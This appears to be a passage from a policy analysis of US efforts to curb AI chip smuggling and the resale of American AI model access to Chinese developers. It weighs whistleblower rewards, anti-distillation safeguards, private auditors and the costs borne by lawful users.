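The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. A House committee approved the House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), in April 2026, but the full House had not voted on it by June.

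Rewards suit this kind of offence because many people see part of it. A scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro involves warehouse workers, freight agents, bookkeepers and a compliance team that someone has to rush. Each of them can weigh a salary against a possible reward. If BIS paid informants 20 per cent of what it collected, a $20 million fine would bring a single informant $4 million, more than the smuggler's profit in the earlier example. But a reward paid out of fines is worth nothing if the offender is a shell company that can't pay, so the programme would probably work best against insiders at substantial firms.

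### Can the government break the resale market?

Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to go after the resellers of American AI models in China. These resellers are easy to find, since they advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment through WeChat and Alipay.

A June 2026 essay in Lawfare lists the US government's main tools against Chinese AI companies as Entity List additions, financial sanctions and criminal prosecutions. Each has a weakness against a reseller in Beijing. The Entity List restricts exports, and hosted access to a model probably doesn't count as an export. Prosecutors can charge someone who uses stolen cards or forged identities with fraud, but they cannot easily arrest a person in Beijing. Sanctions could cut a reseller off from American banks, but this would have little effect if its customers pay in yuan through Chinese apps.

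The better targets are outside China. Some of the people who supply resellers with foreign accounts live in countries that cooperate with American police. Microsoft, an American company, owns GitHub and could remove the advertisements there. These measures would raise resellers' costs, but it is untested whether they would shut down the market, since there appears to have been no public American prosecution of anyone for reselling access to hosted models.

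Uren expects the market to survive because the trade is lucrative enough for resellers to adjust to anything short of an outright ban. He dismisses the measures the White House offered in April, which included sharing information and "exploring" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. He sees more promise in penalising particular firms, such as Alibaba, which has more to lose than a small reseller because it has shares listed in New York and business in the United States. But he doubts that the administration would risk a confrontation with Beijing, a concern that had reportedly already kept DeepSeek off the Entity List.

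Uren wrote this in July, before Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 per cent or more. That report doesn't contradict him, because the safeguards can work without closing the market. A reseller's customer can still get a contract translated or a program debugged, but a laboratory can no longer easily get the model's full reasoning. Measures that make resold access less useful to distillers may therefore do more than measures that try to stop resale.

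### The delays of November 2026

The best recent evidence that restrictions slow Chinese developers is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (26 November 2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month. Two people familiar with the matter said it had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and thought the new limits on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

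Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which has not yet happened.

The rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, and data centres have until February to get licences for existing customers, so it can hardly explain why a model due in November was late. Anthropic's safeguards could explain the delay, since they were in place by October. But only one anonymous person linked them to the delay, and developers miss release dates for many reasons, including ordinary trouble with training a model several times larger than the last.

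On 23 November Zhipu released a different model, GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is even roughly right, one effect of the restrictions was to make Zhipu use its computing power more efficiently. The delay is evidence that crackdowns achieve something, but a few months falls far short of stopping a competitor.

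Chinese authorities can offset some of the pressure. The June essay in Lawfare notes that American controls restrict supply but can't affect the rewards that Chinese governments offer. Beijing's city government, for instance, was taking applications for vouchers that help companies pay for computing power. Vouchers don't increase the supply of chips, so they help least when chips are scarce, but they do help developers pay the higher prices that enforcement causes.

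### Do restrictions push users towards open models?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Barring people from supervised American services may therefore send them to models that nobody supervises.

The resale market suggests that barred users in China switch to open models less than one might expect. They can download strong Chinese models for free, yet many pay to reach American ones through strangers' accounts. Users are more likely to switch for ordinary work, where the best closed models have a smaller advantage. British and American tests of Kimi K3 indicated that the best closed models were still well ahead at difficult hacking.

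Lawful users abroad may be more willing to switch. A firm in Toronto that lost its main AI model overnight in June has a practical reason to keep an open model in reserve. Its risk comes less from rules against barred recipients than from orders that don't distinguish those recipients from other users. Nobody appears to have published a count of the customers who switched, so the size of this effect is unknown.

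### Would private auditors help?

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for accredited private auditors is appealing partly because it would allow many more visits. A hundred auditors making 50 visits each a year would add 5,000 to the roughly 1,000 to 1,500 that BIS makes, and BIS could charge the companies for the visits. BIS already orders audits in some settlements, including the one with Applied Materials.

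Accredited auditors would also give the system somebody to punish. An auditing firm has a reputation and a licence to lose, unlike Kestrel.

An auditor that Kestrel chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their inspections. Rechecking one visit in 20 would mean 250 repeat visits a year, well within BIS's present capacity. An auditor who falsified 20 reports would then have a 64 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked.

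Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that replica servers fooled the manufacturer's private auditors. Better training might have exposed the replicas, but nobody has tested how often accredited auditors catch a determined evader. The auditors would also need permission to work in China, which American officials have struggled to get. The proposal looks most useful in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where data centres have good reason to admit auditors because they want to keep buying American chips.

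### What lawful users pay

The June 2026 shutdown had the highest visible cost, because American customers as well as foreign ones lost the two models. Uren thinks such an order would probably have stopped distillation of those models, but only because nobody could use them. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) quotes a complaint that Canadians lost the models while advanced chips could still go to China, though those chips needed licences.

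The uncertainty continued after the shutdown ended. According to S&P Global, senior Democrat Gregory Meeks complained at the House hearing in July that the government increasingly makes major decisions through private letters to single companies. Businesses that build on American models can't plan around rules they have never seen. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

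Identity checks burden each user much less but affect far more people. If ten million customers each spent five minutes photographing a passport and their own face, the total would be about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. If the system wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, 100,000 honest people would need help or lose access. Resellers can still pay somebody in a poor country to pass the same check. The checks are easier to justify for the most capable models, or for accounts that already look suspicious, than for every user.

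The new licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia, apply to every buyer there that isn't American-owned. A Malaysian university that had to rent 64 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 90 days while it waited for a licence would pay about $1 million. That estimate uses The Business Times's late-2026 figure of $7.19 an hour per chip.

The wait for a licence could grow, because the budget request is almost entirely for enforcement and, as Sheppard Mullin notes, little of the increase would support licensing. BIS has also just given its licensing officers more work. A data centre in Johor with an American parent can take delivery while its Malaysian competitor waits for a decision.
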